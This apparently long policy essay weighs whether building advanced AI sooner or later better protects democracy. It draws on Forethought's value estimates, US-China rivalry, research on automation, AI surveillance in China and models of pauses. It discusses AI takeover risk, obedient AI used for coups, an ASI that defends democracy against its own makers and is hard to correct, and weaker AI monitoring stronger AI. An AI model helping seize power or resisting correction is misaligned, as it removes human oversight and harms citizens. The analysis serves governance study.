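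Forethought expects a larger shift than that, over a longer period. It thinks the United States will very likely lead if companies fully automate AI research by 2027, but that by 2045 China would be about as likely to lead. If "very likely" means 90 percent, China's chance rises by about 40 points over 18 years, or about 18 points over eight years at a steady rate. That 18-point rise would lower the expected score of the leading country by 0.09, more than any of the three straight-line projections would.

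Whether time favours China is disputed. Aschenbrenner thinks China could build power stations and data centres faster than the United States and steal American algorithms. In the decade before he wrote, China added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Anthropic is more confident of the American position and cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. If that gap keeps widening, waiting a few years might not help China at all. Over twenty years, though, China would have a much better chance of making its own advanced chips.

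The comparison with China also depends on who delays. By Anthropic's account, American companies were at least several months ahead in May 2026, so an eight-year American pause that China ignored would give China the lead. That would do far more harm to democracy than eight years of ordinary backsliding. If both countries paused together, neither would necessarily gain on the other. Backsliding therefore matters most for a long delay that both countries observe.

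Aschenbrenner thinks such an agreement is fanciful, because each side would fear that the other was about to break it and win. If he is right, a long joint delay is unrealistic. Bostrom is a little more hopeful about a short one, in which both countries suspend their largest training runs and let inspectors check that their main data centres are idle.

### The case for waiting until governments improve

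The same reasoning can support a delay. If American democracy has recently declined and is likely to recover, building advanced AI now would put it under an unusually bad government instead of the better one likely to follow. Anyone who accepts that when AI arrives determines whose values last has to take the possibility of recovery as seriously as the fear of further decline.

Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. A delay of about a year would give American voters a chance to choose another president first. With a shorter delay, from late 2026 into 2027, the technology would arrive under a new Congress whose majority has good reason to investigate the executive.

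Bright Line Watch's experts forecast a rating for 2032 of 72 under a Democratic president and 49 under a Republican endorsed by Trump. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average is about 60, the same as the experts' rating in July 2026. On these forecasts, waiting for the election improves the expected rating only if a Democrat, or a Republican without Trump's endorsement, is more likely than not to win. The experts tend to be too pessimistic about future events, which slightly strengthens the case for waiting.

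Some people in online debates about AI risk argue that anyone who speeds up American AI is now strengthening a government that is becoming authoritarian. Early in Trump's second term, one of them expected that the United States would soon stop being a democracy, which would remove the usual reason for wanting it to lead in AI. The midterms count against that forecast, but they don't settle whether a president with advanced AI would leave office.

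These critics also doubt that democracies would recover as they usually do. American institutions have survived bad presidents partly because officials, soldiers and judges could refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do much of their work, a president might no longer need their cooperation. A country's past recoveries would then be a poor reason to expect another, and it would be more important for AI to arrive under a government with working checks.

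The usual reply is that China would be worse. Even if American democracy were badly weakened, the government would probably face stronger checks from courts, state governments and independent newspapers than the Chinese Communist Party does. China also has no national election in which voters could remove its leaders. One participant in these debates wondered whether AI companies' new offices in Switzerland offered an alternative to both countries. Another answered that the companies would still be mostly American-owned.

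The reply is a persuasive reason to keep China from leading but a weaker reason to want AI sooner, because the United States could stay ahead while both countries moved more slowly. It supports speed only if the United States would lose its lead by slowing down. Even then, keeping the lead and restraining the president are separate tasks, and Congress could work on both.

The choice between hurrying and waiting also depends on what else a delay would achieve. If AI systems took all control from humans, it would no longer matter whether the government that built them had been democratic. A delay could therefore be worth some loss of democracy if it greatly reduced the risk of AI takeover. If it did nothing for safety, it would need a political justification. Estimates of this trade-off vary widely.

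### Whether anyone can predict the effect

Some supporters of faster AI would reject both the argument from backsliding and the case for waiting, because they think nobody can predict how the timing of AI will affect the distant future. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty years, despite having plenty of data. A claim about the next billion years deserves much less trust, and almost nobody would accept such a claim as a reason to enter a disastrous war.

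On this view, the main reasons to build AI quickly are faster medical progress and economic growth for people alive today. A delay could still be worthwhile if it improved safety enough. Waiting one year would be justified if it cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but waiting ten years to cut it by one point would not.

This objection weakens the argument from backsliding, even though it comes from people who want AI soon. Lock-in was the main reason to think a small decline in democracy could matter so much. Without lock-in, later governments can repair the damage done by a slightly worse government in 2033. The objection equally weakens the case for delaying AI to lock in better institutions.

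However, the comparison with housing policy is not quite fair. The effects of a housing policy fade because later governments can change it and people can move, but lock-in would prevent the corresponding changes to institutions. If AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, we could easily predict that its effects would last.

It would still be hard to predict whether an earlier or a later date would produce better institutions. Forecasters would have to know which country will lead, who will govern it and how far AI will change its politics. The reversal of the democratic trend after 2003 suggests that forecasts made two decades ahead could be badly wrong. Forecasts made two or three years ahead have a better chance of being right, because the candidates, courts and companies are mostly known. A forecast of who will govern the United States in 2029 is also uncertain, but it is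 a much more useful guide to AI timing than the average democracy score of 179 countries.

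## How advanced AI could itself weaken or protect democracy

AI might change existing institutions, whereas the case for building it sooner assumes it would preserve them. If AI removes rulers' reasons for tolerating elections, even a healthy democracy could become a dictatorship during the transition, and its democracy score when AI arrived would matter little. AI could also help parliaments, regulators and voters do their jobs better.

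Nobody can test these possibilities directly yet. The nearest evidence comes from the history of democracy, from oil states and from China's use of facial recognition.

### Why industrial economies suited democracy

States have existed for about five thousand years, and for most of that time nearly all were dictatorships. Democracy became common only in the past two hundred years. Trends of that length can reverse. A few ancient Greek states were roughly democratic for about two centuries and then stopped, and Europe's witch hunts rose and faded over a similar period. But Christianity and Islam have kept spreading for far longer, so we can infer little from democracy's short history about whether it will last unless we know why it spread.

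In an influential theory, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites resist democracy because ordinary people may vote to take their wealth. In their account, elites give way when democracy becomes less of a threat to them or when denying people the vote becomes more dangerous, and industrialisation brought both changes.

In a farming economy, the rich own land, which a new government can easily divide among the poor. A car factory is much harder to divide without ruining it, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also gain from some things voters want, such as schools that train skilled workers. Repression also became harder as economies industrialized, because workers in cities could gather in large crowds, armies needed conscripts, and a strike in one place could stop production in many others.

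Full automation could remove the reasons the rich have to accept democracy. If machines did nearly every job better and more cheaply than people, the rich would have less to fear from ending democracy, because strikes would disrupt little, armies would not need conscripts, and machines could break up protests. The rich would also have more to lose from keeping it. Most people would live on welfare payments or investments, so many would want heavy redistribution. The rich would get little in return, because an educated public would no longer raise their profits.

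One advocate of this argument thinks there is about a four in five chance that democracy will be much less common in a thousand years, if people and states still exist. A reader replied that it is too early to give such a figure before anyone has counted how often two-century-old trends last. Some cases also fit the theory poorly. India became a democracy while most of its people worked on farms, and the Soviet Union industrialised without becoming one.

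### Six advantages that automation could remove

In *Tearing at the Seams?*, Von Knebel (2026) reviewed research on democracy's success and picked out three reasons rulers extended the vote and three reasons democracies then lasted. The table lists them in that order, with the effect automation might have on each.

| What helped democracy | What automation could change |
|---|---|
| Growing equality and mobile capital made voters less threatening to the rich | The owners of computing power and data could pull far ahead of everyone else |
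| Rulers needed willing soldiers and taxpayers for large wars | Drones could replace many of the soldiers |
| Employers needed educated workers | AI could do skilled work |
| Democracies grew and innovated faster | AI could innovate under any kind of government |
| Democracies won more of their wars | Automated weapons do not depend on soldiers' loyalty |
| Democracies handled information better than central planners | AI could let a central government process far more information |

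Von Knebel thinks the last advantage is the most likely to disappear. Soviet planners could not collect and use enough information to run an economy from Moscow. An AI system might be able to, and a government that ignores privacy could give that system more data.

The evidence for the six advantages is uneven. Most European countries passed their universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars, which fits the idea that rulers traded votes for military service. The evidence that democracies are more innovative is much weaker. One study of 132 countries over 37 years found autocracies less innovative, but other studies found no such link. If those studies are right, democracies have no innovation advantage to lose.

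Von Knebel also doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason for democracy's rise, because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned about 15 guns per 100 people in 2007 but still needed NATO's air force to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. Gun ownership is a poor test of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, in which workers threaten elites mainly with strikes and crowds. Von Knebel himself recounts that Earl Grey, the prime minister who widened the British franchise in 1832, reportedly wanted reform to prevent a revolution.

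AI might also help democracy by making countries richer, since rich democracies rarely collapse. However, research that von Knebel cites found that wealth makes a decline less likely to begin but gives no protection once it has begun. If that pattern holds, an AI boom would mainly help democracies that are not already in decline.

### States that no longer need their citizens

People can lose their influence without a ruler deciding to abolish elections. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because institutions cannot run without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. In the United States, for example, wages and other pay for work have made up about 60 percent of national income for over a century.

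States depend on their citizens for money, force and administration. Citizens pay most of the taxes, so governments have a reason to keep them healthy, educated and productive. Soldiers and police come from the population, and they may refuse to fire on it. Officials and judges use their own judgment when they apply the law. If AI systems earned the money, guarded the streets and drafted the rulings, a government would lose much less by neglecting its citizens.

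Competition would push states in this direction even if nobody wanted the result. A country that kept people in charge of its defence or economy might fall behind one that handed these tasks to faster machines. Companies that profited from automation could also use their wealth to lobby for more of it. Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI system do what its owner wants would not solve the problem, because the owner faces the same pressure. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

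In the milder version of their scenario, elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means, until voters and even ministers have little effect on the outcome. The usual measures of democracy might miss this because governments would still lose elections and newspapers would still criticise them. A country could keep a high Liberal Democracy Index score while its citizens controlled less and less.

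Oil states are the closest existing comparison. Their governments live on oil income instead of taxes on citizens' work, and political scientists have long argued that this makes them less responsive. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) goes further and attributes abject poverty among most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman to governments' weak incentives to look after citizens. But the Saudi and Omani governments use oil money to pay for public services and buy support, so that description is not fair to those two countries. The comparison fits a narrower worry that people could live comfortably under a government they cannot remove.

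Von Knebel cites research showing that oil economies are more likely to slide into authoritarian rule. Norway is an exception, since it was a stable democracy when it found oil in the 1960s and remained one. It may have been lucky, but its experience suggests that new wealth does less damage when voters and courts already control the government that receives it.

### Whether votes and ownership could protect people

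Pensioners are another reason to doubt that people need economic power to keep political power. Most of them do no paid work, cannot strike and will never serve in an army, yet governments treat them with great care because they vote. But pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials who would object if a government cancelled elections, and a fully automated state would have no such workers, soldiers or officials.

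Ownership could give people a different kind of influence. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might share in the growth through investments, redistribution or a basic income. If most citizens owned a substantial part of the AI economy, the government would still depend on taxing them. But their ownership would depend on courts and police to enforce it, and a government that no longer needed its citizens could take their shares.

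*Token Taxes* therefore recommends taxing AI now, before governments lose their reason to help people. The timing makes sense because voters can best secure a share of the proceeds while politicians still need them. However, a tax on AI, like oil, also gives the state income that does not come from its citizens. The tax would protect people better if the law required the state to pay much of the money directly to them and made this hard for a later government to reverse.

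Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios leave out conflict. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes each problem worse, but hardly any that would slow it down. People who expect to lose their jobs or influence will organise, and their expectations can matter as much as what AI has actually done. Just as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause withdrawals that make it fail, fear of AI could lead to strikes, new parties or bans long before machines can replace most workers.

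This is a good objection to the idea that societies would drift into powerlessness without noticing. It is less reassuring about the outcome, because the first people to mobilise might support a strongman who promised to protect their jobs. A protest movement would also have to win lasting protections fairly early, before automation took away the leverage it needs.

### Coups without willing soldiers

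A small group might use AI to take power long before the whole economy is automated. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in a 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups.

In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, an interview with Gultasli, Davidson describes how people's ability to refuse orders restrains leaders today. Soldiers have a duty to disobey illegal orders, and civil servants who doubt that an order is lawful can ask questions and delay. A president who wants to spy on opponents therefore has to persuade or frighten hundreds of people. If the president replaced these soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed every instruction, one person could command an army and a civil service.

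The plotter could also be the head of an AI company. Davidson expects that a company whose AI could improve itself might keep the best version for its own research instead of selling it. A company might also limit access for safety. Davidson gives the example of Anthropic, which held back its model Claude Mythos from wide release because it was so good at hacking. Limiting access keeps dangerous tools from criminals, but it might also leave extraordinary power with a few hundred or a few thousand people. Progress from better software is especially hard for outsiders to monitor because it doesn't require a new data centre.

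Weakened checks would probably make such a coup easier. Suppose that each person whose help a plot needs decides independently whether to obey, and that the plot succeeds only if they all do. The table shows how often it would succeed.

| People the plotter needs | Each is 90% likely to obey | Each is 98% likely to obey |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.003% | 13% |
| 20 | 12% | 67% |

Automation moves a country down the table, because the plot then needs 20 people instead of 100. Backsliding moves it to the right, because a leader who has replaced independent officials with loyal ones can expect fewer refusals. With only one of these changes, the plot is still more likely to fail than succeed, but with both it has a two-in-three chance of success. The numbers are invented, and real officials watch one another, so they tend to obey or refuse in groups. Even so, the calculation suggests why it is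 more dangerous to give obedient AI to a president who already faces little resistance from Congress.

Legislatures and courts matter most before military AI is in use. They can demand to know what instructions it follows, refuse to fund it, or require it to reject illegal orders. A legislature that rarely questions the executive may let an automated force enter service without any of these checks. Courts could still rule against the government afterwards, but someone would have to enforce the ruling.

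*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* is more pessimistic. In its main example, an American defence agency builds the first artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human, and the head of the project decides to take over. If the president sends troops, the ASI can defeat them, and if Congress passes a law, the agency can ignore it. On this view, it makes no difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds ASI first.

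A commenter on the essay objected that a single winner is far from certain, because many companies in rival countries are competing. The commenter also argued that overwhelming military force did not give the United States political control of Vietnam, Iraq or Afghanistan, that people inside an organisation often leak or sabotage an illegitimate plan, and that data centres need electricity and staff from the country around them. These objections are convincing for AI that still depends on people. They are weaker for a system that could do the work of engineers, soldiers and administrators, because its owner would no longer need most of the people who might refuse to cooperate.

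The essay describes two possible ways to avoid this outcome. AI might improve slowly enough, and spread widely enough, that no new version could overpower all the copies of the previous one. Or the ASI itself might protect democracy by refusing orders that violate people's rights. Davidson similarly considers it critical that AI systems used in government do not obey every instruction.

Somebody has to decide what the AI will refuse to do. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the government objected to a private company making that choice. If the government makes it, the president could remove the refusals. Laws requiring published rules and outside audits would avoid leaving the choice to either the company or the government. The essay adds that an AI that defended democracy against everyone, including its makers, would be very hard to correct if they had designed it badly. It might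 also prevent people from ever adopting a better system of government.

### What AI surveillance has done in China

Arguments about obedient armies are speculative, but governments have used AI to control people for more than a decade. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied facial recognition in China. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and found about 28,000 purchases from facial-recognition companies by police and other security agencies.

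Local police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (roughly the size of a large county or small province) rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Based on the study's averages, roughly 18 more incidents led to about 0.7 more contracts. Purchases had increased only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that police were mainly reacting to it.

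Unrest and police spending might still have risen together for some other reason, such as fast economic growth. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used local weather, which police do not control. A thunderstorm, for example, can keep people at home on a day when protests break out elsewhere in China. Unrest predicted from local weather was also followed by more purchases, and this effect was nearly twice as large.

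They then found that weather which normally brings people onto the streets caused less unrest in prefectures where the police had already bought more AI. Purchases by hospitals, schools and banks had no such effect, so greater wealth or modernity probably doesn't explain the result. Police forces that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer staff, and a larger share of those hires worked at desks. This is a small, early example of AI replacing the people a government relies on for control.

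The purchases also helped the companies. Two years after a first police contract that followed unrest, a company had produced about 49 percent more software than it otherwise would have, including products for ordinary businesses. Its chance of starting to export roughly tripled. An autocracy's spending on repression can therefore improve its AI industry, which undermines the hope that dictatorships will always fall behind in technology.

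The study's records of unrest come from news reports, which could be censored, although the researchers give reasons to think that Chinese censors mostly leave local incidents alone. Beraja and colleagues also say that AI is not the main reason for China's political stability. Because China was a closed autocracy throughout the period studied, the findings show that AI can help a dictatorship survive, but not that it can turn a democracy into one.

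In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI, and more likely to buy it from China, especially after unrest at home. In an earlier version of the paper, they found no such pattern in AI bought from the United States, or in other advanced technology bought from China.

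These imports coincided with a wider decline in the buyers' institutions. The cameras may not have caused the decline, since a government set on suppressing its opponents may both buy surveillance equipment and weaken the courts. But if the technology works abroad as it does in China, it could make such declines harder to reverse. Democracies that broke down have often recovered within a few years, sometimes because mass protest forced a recovery. Past recovery rates may therefore overstate the chance of recovery in the future.

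### How AI could strengthen democracy

Most of the abilities that make AI useful to an autocrat could also help a democratic government serve its citizens. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) use Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that freedom survives in a "narrow corridor" between a state too strong to resist and one too weak to govern. AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, by giving the state perfect surveillance or by giving private groups so much power that the state loses control.

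Staying in the corridor would require governments to become more capable and more accountable at the same time. American tax audits show how AI might help. The tax agency uses simple software to select low-income families who claim a particular tax credit for audit, because their returns are easy to check automatically. Black single mothers face more audits as a result. A more capable system could consider a family's circumstances and also examine the complicated returns of the rich.

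AI could also help governments learn what the public thinks. Officials cannot read millions of comments on a proposed law, but an AI system could read them and summarise where people agree. The social network X already uses a simpler program to do something like this. Its Community Notes feature lets users add corrections to misleading posts, and favours notes that people on different political sides find helpful. Anyone can inspect the program's code, which gives users a reason to trust it.

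Better tools do not help if nobody acts on what they find. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose AI identified fraudulent companies, which inspectors confirmed did not exist. But the department responded slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up. A parliament that does not want to investigate the executive would probably make just as little use of an AI investigator.

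Speed is another reason to bring AI into democratic institutions. Davidson thinks that technology and political crises may eventually move about ten times faster than they do now, so a week of negotiation would cause as much delay as more than two months does today. Governments might respond by giving one leader emergency powers. Davidson would prefer that AI systems quickly work out possible agreements for each side, which elected leaders would then approve or reject.

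Advanced AI could weaken democracy if human approval of its decisions became a formality. Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, point out that people are bad at supervising automated systems that usually work well. If an AGI governed better than politicians, citizens might let it carry out their decisions, then make decisions for them, and finally set their priorities. The public would then have given up governing itself, even though no one had seized power. Lazar and Pascal think people should first decide together whether to build AGI at all, instead of leaving the choice to a few companies.

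Bullock and colleagues expect many civil servants to become supervisors of AI systems that do most of the work. This could make public services cheaper and fairer, but it would also remove many of the people who can now refuse an unlawful order, a drawback that supporters of efficient government tend to understate. A government that automates its offices would need another check on such orders, such as independent bodies that can inspect the systems and switch them off.

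### What a democratic lead would protect

Davidson agrees with Anthropic and Aschenbrenner that democracies should develop advanced AI before autocracies do. The evidence from China supports this, because a government that already uses AI against protesters would probably use better AI the same way and might sell it to others.

But a lead over China would not protect Americans from their own government, or other democracies from the United States. Davidson expects the most powerful systems to be overwhelmingly under American control. Britain and most of Europe would then need American permission to use systems as essential to their security as skilled people are today. He suggests they bargain for guaranteed access while they still control parts of the chip supply chain, and even demand the ability to shut down American data centres if the United States breaks its promise.

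An American president seems very unlikely to accept that demand. But the proposal shows that a "democratic lead" may mean a lead for one country, whose voters make up at most about 4 percent of humanity. The lead would protect other free countries only as long as the American government chose to respect them, so its value depends on the strength of American checks and balances.

### Why safeguards matter more than the date

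If automation removes the conditions that let democracy flourish, building AI sooner only removes them sooner. A country with excellent institutions in 2028 could lose them by 2035. Building AI sooner would help only if having better institutions when it arrives made them much more likely to survive, and if a delay would do nothing else to protect them.

A rough calculation compares these effects. Extending the past trend lowers the GDP-weighted Liberal Democracy Index from about 0.38 to 0.31 over eight years. If democracy has a 50 percent chance of surviving AI that arrives now, and its loss would leave a score of about zero, the expected score is 0.19. An eight-year delay would give the same expected score if it raised the chance of survival to 61 percent, while a one-year delay would need to raise it only to a little over 51 percent.

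Nobody knows the real chance of survival, and a world average is a crude guide to the few countries that matter most. But raising that chance by one percentage point in a year seems a modest goal. A single law requiring military AI to refuse illegal orders, with inspectors to check compliance, might well raise it by more.

Delay alone would not produce such a law. A ruling party that expects to control obedient AI has little reason to restrict it, and backsliding makes it easier for that party to block anyone who tries. Eight years of delay under governments like that could leave democracy weaker and no better protected. This part of the argument from backsliding is sound, but it supports passing safeguards sooner rather than building AI sooner.

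Davidson does not think AI companies should pause now, but he expects that a pause may soon become necessary and wants countries to negotiate the terms beforehand. For now, he favours making companies disclose how they train and test their systems, so that outsiders can look for hidden biases towards the company or its leaders. Legislators would also find it easier to set conditions on AI in the army and the civil service before these are automated, because the executive would still need people to carry out its orders.

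## Estimates of how the value of the future depends on AI's arrival date

How well the world would handle advanced AI in 2027, 2035 or 2045 depends on many things besides democracy, including which country leads and how fast AI improves once it can do its own research. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) combines these into one number for each date. This is the rough research note, also published under a slightly different title, in which Forethought expects authoritarian countries to gain influence if AI takes longer. Forethought wrote it to help people decide which scenarios to prepare for, not to recommend a date. Its authors, whom Delaney names in *What timelines to act on* as Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, each made their own estimates.

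### Three dates and four conditions

Each scenario is defined by the year when AI first becomes able to do all AI research without human help. If that happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very probably build transformative AI, most governments will barely have begun to use AI, and progress after full automation will probably be very fast. In the 2035 scenario, AI at today's level will have had most of a decade to spread through the economy, and China will have a substantial chance of leading. In the 2045 scenario, the United States and China will be about equally likely to lead, and progress after full automation will probably be slower than in the other two scenarios.

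For each date, Taylor and MacAskill estimated the value of the future if AI does not take over. On their scale, 0 is the value of the future after an AI takeover and 1 is the value of the best future people could achieve. They assume that almost all the expected value comes from the chance of a future close to the best one, and that reaching it requires four things:

value = P(no extreme power concentration) × P(no other catastrophe) × P(good enough values) × P(no failure of reflection or bargaining)

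Each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold. Extreme power concentration means fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. The other catastrophes are mainly engineered pandemics and wars between great powers. Enough people with power must hold good enough values, meaning values that would lead to the right ones after careful reflection. The last condition fails if people lock in their values too early or suppress important truths, or if groups with different values cannot strike bargains that benefit them all.

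| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme power concentration | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
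| Published total | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Both put 2035 first. Taylor's total for 2035 is 29 percent higher than for 2027, and MacAskill's is 54 percent higher.

MacAskill's totals are much lower than Taylor's, mostly because of the row on values. MacAskill gives some weight to the idea that only people already broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism, the view that we should do the most good for everyone, have good enough values. By this demanding standard, a peaceful, free and prosperous democracy that never got close to the best possible future would count for almost nothing, so a total of 0.044 does not mean a 96 percent chance of disaster. Anyone who would be content with a free and prosperous world needs a different estimate.

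Taylor's total for 2045 also seems to be wrong. Multiplying the four figures gives 0.157 instead of 0.14, and rounding to whole percentages is too small to explain the gap. (MacAskill's figures for 2045 give 0.042 instead of 0.043, a negligible difference.) The correction raises Taylor's estimate for 2045 slightly, but 2045 still ranks last for both Taylor and MacAskill.

### How much of the estimate depends on China

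Taylor gives enough detail to reconstruct the first row. The risk of extreme power concentration depends on whether China or the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every other country.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that China dominates | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance that the United States dominates | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Risk of extreme concentration if China dominates | 50% | 50% | 50% |
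| Risk of extreme concentration if the United States dominates | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| Overall risk | 24% | 20.5% | 27.5% |

For 2027, the overall risk is 0.10 × 0.50 plus 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24 percent, which leaves the 76 percent in Taylor's first row. The result for 2035 also matches. For 2045, the calculation leaves 72.5 percent instead of 75, but that difference would not explain the wrong total either.

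The American part of the risk falls from about 19 percentage points in 2027 to 2.5 in 2045, because Taylor expects that slower progress and better preparation will make a coup harder. The Chinese part rises from 5 points to 25, so on these figures almost all of the risk from a late date comes from the possibility that China leads.

Forethought also says 2045 scores worst overall mainly because of the growing influence of authoritarian governments. This is clearer in MacAskill's figures than in Taylor's. MacAskill's largest drop between 2035 and 2045 is in good enough values, which MacAskill thinks depend heavily on whether China or the United States dominates. Taylor's largest drop is in the last row, from 55 to 40 percent, partly because Taylor considers an open society more likely in 2035. But Taylor also worries that AI-made ideologies would distort people's values more if AI arrives late.

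Neither Taylor nor MacAskill bases the case against a late date on measured backsliding. Someone who cites these numbers as evidence that democratic decline makes waiting dangerous is citing a conclusion they reached for another reason.

Taylor suggested that Chinese dominance might be better in one respect. If AI can produce extremely persuasive falsehoods, a state that controls information might protect people from them. MacAskill mentions this but still expects open societies to be better at finding the best ideas. Taylor's suggestion seems weak, because a censor has to know which ideas are false and has a strong incentive to treat criticism of the government as false.

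### Adding backsliding to the estimate

Taylor's figures can be used to calculate how bad backsliding would have to be before 2027 looked better than 2035, though Forethought did not do this. The most direct way is to raise only the risk of extreme concentration of power under US dominance in 2035, since weaker courts and a weaker Congress would make a coup easier.

| Risk under US dominance in 2035 | Value of the future in 2035 |
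|---|---|
| 10% (Taylor's figure) | 0.27 |
| 22% (the same as in 2027) | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.24 |
| 43% | 0.21 (the same as in 2027) |

The risk would have to more than quadruple, to about 43 percent, for AI arriving in 2027 to look as good as AI arriving in 2035. On MacAskill's figures, it would have to rise from about 10 percent to 62 percent. Even if backsliding cancelled all the progress that Taylor expects in preventing an American coup, 2035 would still look better.

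However, backsliding would also affect conditions other than the first. A president who had escaped Congress's control might share power with a few hundred loyal people instead of fewer than 20. That would not count as extreme concentration, but it would make it less likely that anyone in power had good values. Censorship would affect the last condition by making it harder for people to discover moral mistakes.

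Small changes in several rows can together eliminate 2035's advantage over 2027. If the American coup risk in 2035 is 22 percent, as in 2027, and backsliding also lowers each of the last two probabilities by five percentage points, to 60 and 50 percent, the value for 2035 falls to 0.21.

So the estimate's conclusion holds if coup risk rises a lot, but not if everything gets moderately worse at once. Nobody knows how to convert a fall in V-Dem's scores into these probabilities, and the worldwide trend is a poor guide to the risk of an American coup. Taylor may also have allowed for some democratic decline already, in which case these calculations count it twice.

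The original ranking is fragile even without backsliding. Taylor calls the figures for the last three conditions "illegible guesses", and both authors warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. They had expected later dates to do best until they considered China's chance of dominating. They consider the numbers less important than the general lesson that the value of avoiding an AI takeover depends on the kind of future that would follow.

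### Takeover risk

The totals all assume that AI does not take over, so they leave out one of the main reasons for wanting more time. To compare the dates fully, one would multiply each total by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

Forethought thinks that chance is probably higher at later dates. More researchers would have worked on the problem for longer, and other sciences might have supplied useful ideas. Slower progress would also help, because many plans for controlling a powerful AI rely on a weaker, trusted one to monitor it, which works badly if each new system is far more capable than the last. However, today's models start with a detailed understanding of human values because they learn from human writing, and a later kind of AI might not.

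Adding takeover risk could change the ranking. On Taylor's corrected figures, the two dates would have equal value if the risk were 33 percent in 2027 and 10 percent in 2045. A larger gap would put 2045 ahead, even though China would have much more influence then.

On Taylor's figures for 2027, a delay that cut takeover risk from 10 to 8 percent would be worthwhile unless it raised the risk of extreme concentration of power under US dominance by more than about two points, from 22 to 24 percent. Backsliding after a bad election could raise that risk enough to outweigh the benefit of the delay.

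If the takeover risk is higher, waiting is clearly better. In an example published by the AI Futures Project, racing to AI better than top human experts carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and capping the risk companies may take lowers this to about 40 percent. The cap would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25 to about 60 percent, and a year or two of ordinary backsliding could not plausibly outweigh that gain. People who agree about democracy may therefore still disagree about whether to wait, because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

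### A late arrival is different from a deliberate delay

Forethought's scenarios differ in the speed of AI progress as well as in their dates. If AI research is not fully automated until 2045, the likely reason is that the problem was hard, and if each improvement is hard to find, progress after full automation will probably be slow too. Much of the estimated benefit of a late date comes from this slower progress.

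Unlike a late arrival caused by technical difficulty, a deliberate delay would not mean that advanced AI was any harder to build. Chips and algorithms could continue to improve in the meantime, so progress might be faster than ever after the pause. The economist Li Gan modelled one scenario in which computing power doubles every six months, which would multiply it about a thousandfold in five years.

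Regulators could limit this effect. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates that a company that restarted after a year could repeat its original pace of progress with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety research. But someone would have to stop the company from using all its computing power to go faster.

The distinction between naturally slower progress and deliberate delay matters a lot if AI is close. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that all the AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect an AI better than the best human researchers in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If they are right, it is already unlikely that naturally slower progress will lead to the 2035 world Forethought imagines. AI could still arrive in 2035, but only if people deliberately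 delayed it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a delay of this kind but does not forecast one. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Parts of such a plan other than the later date would also change Forethought's inputs. For example, a joint agreement could keep China from overtaking the United States, while inspectors and a growing field of safety research could give both governments more warning of danger.

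If the United States stopped alone, China's influence would grow much faster than in Forethought's scenarios. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a rival that starts six months behind and at first gets about four fifths of its progress from the leader's discoveries. The rival has less to copy as it gets closer, so it needs about 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped completely. In this example, a one-year American pause would eliminate the lead.

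A joint pause has a different weakness. If computing power continued to grow, a country that secretly resumed work would reach the frontier faster the longer the pause had lasted, leaving the other less time to respond. The two countries would need to monitor each other more and more closely, until monitoring cost more than the agreement was worth to them. In Gan's main example, this happens after about 19 months, or 32 months if monitoring costs half as much, while the pause in *AI 2040* lasts five years.

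These durations follow from assumed costs and payoffs, so they are not predictions, but they suggest that governments planning a long pause would have to make monitoring very cheap or also restrict the growth of computing power. If a pause collapsed halfway, the race would resume after several years of possible democratic backsliding.

### Bostrom's model of the best launch date

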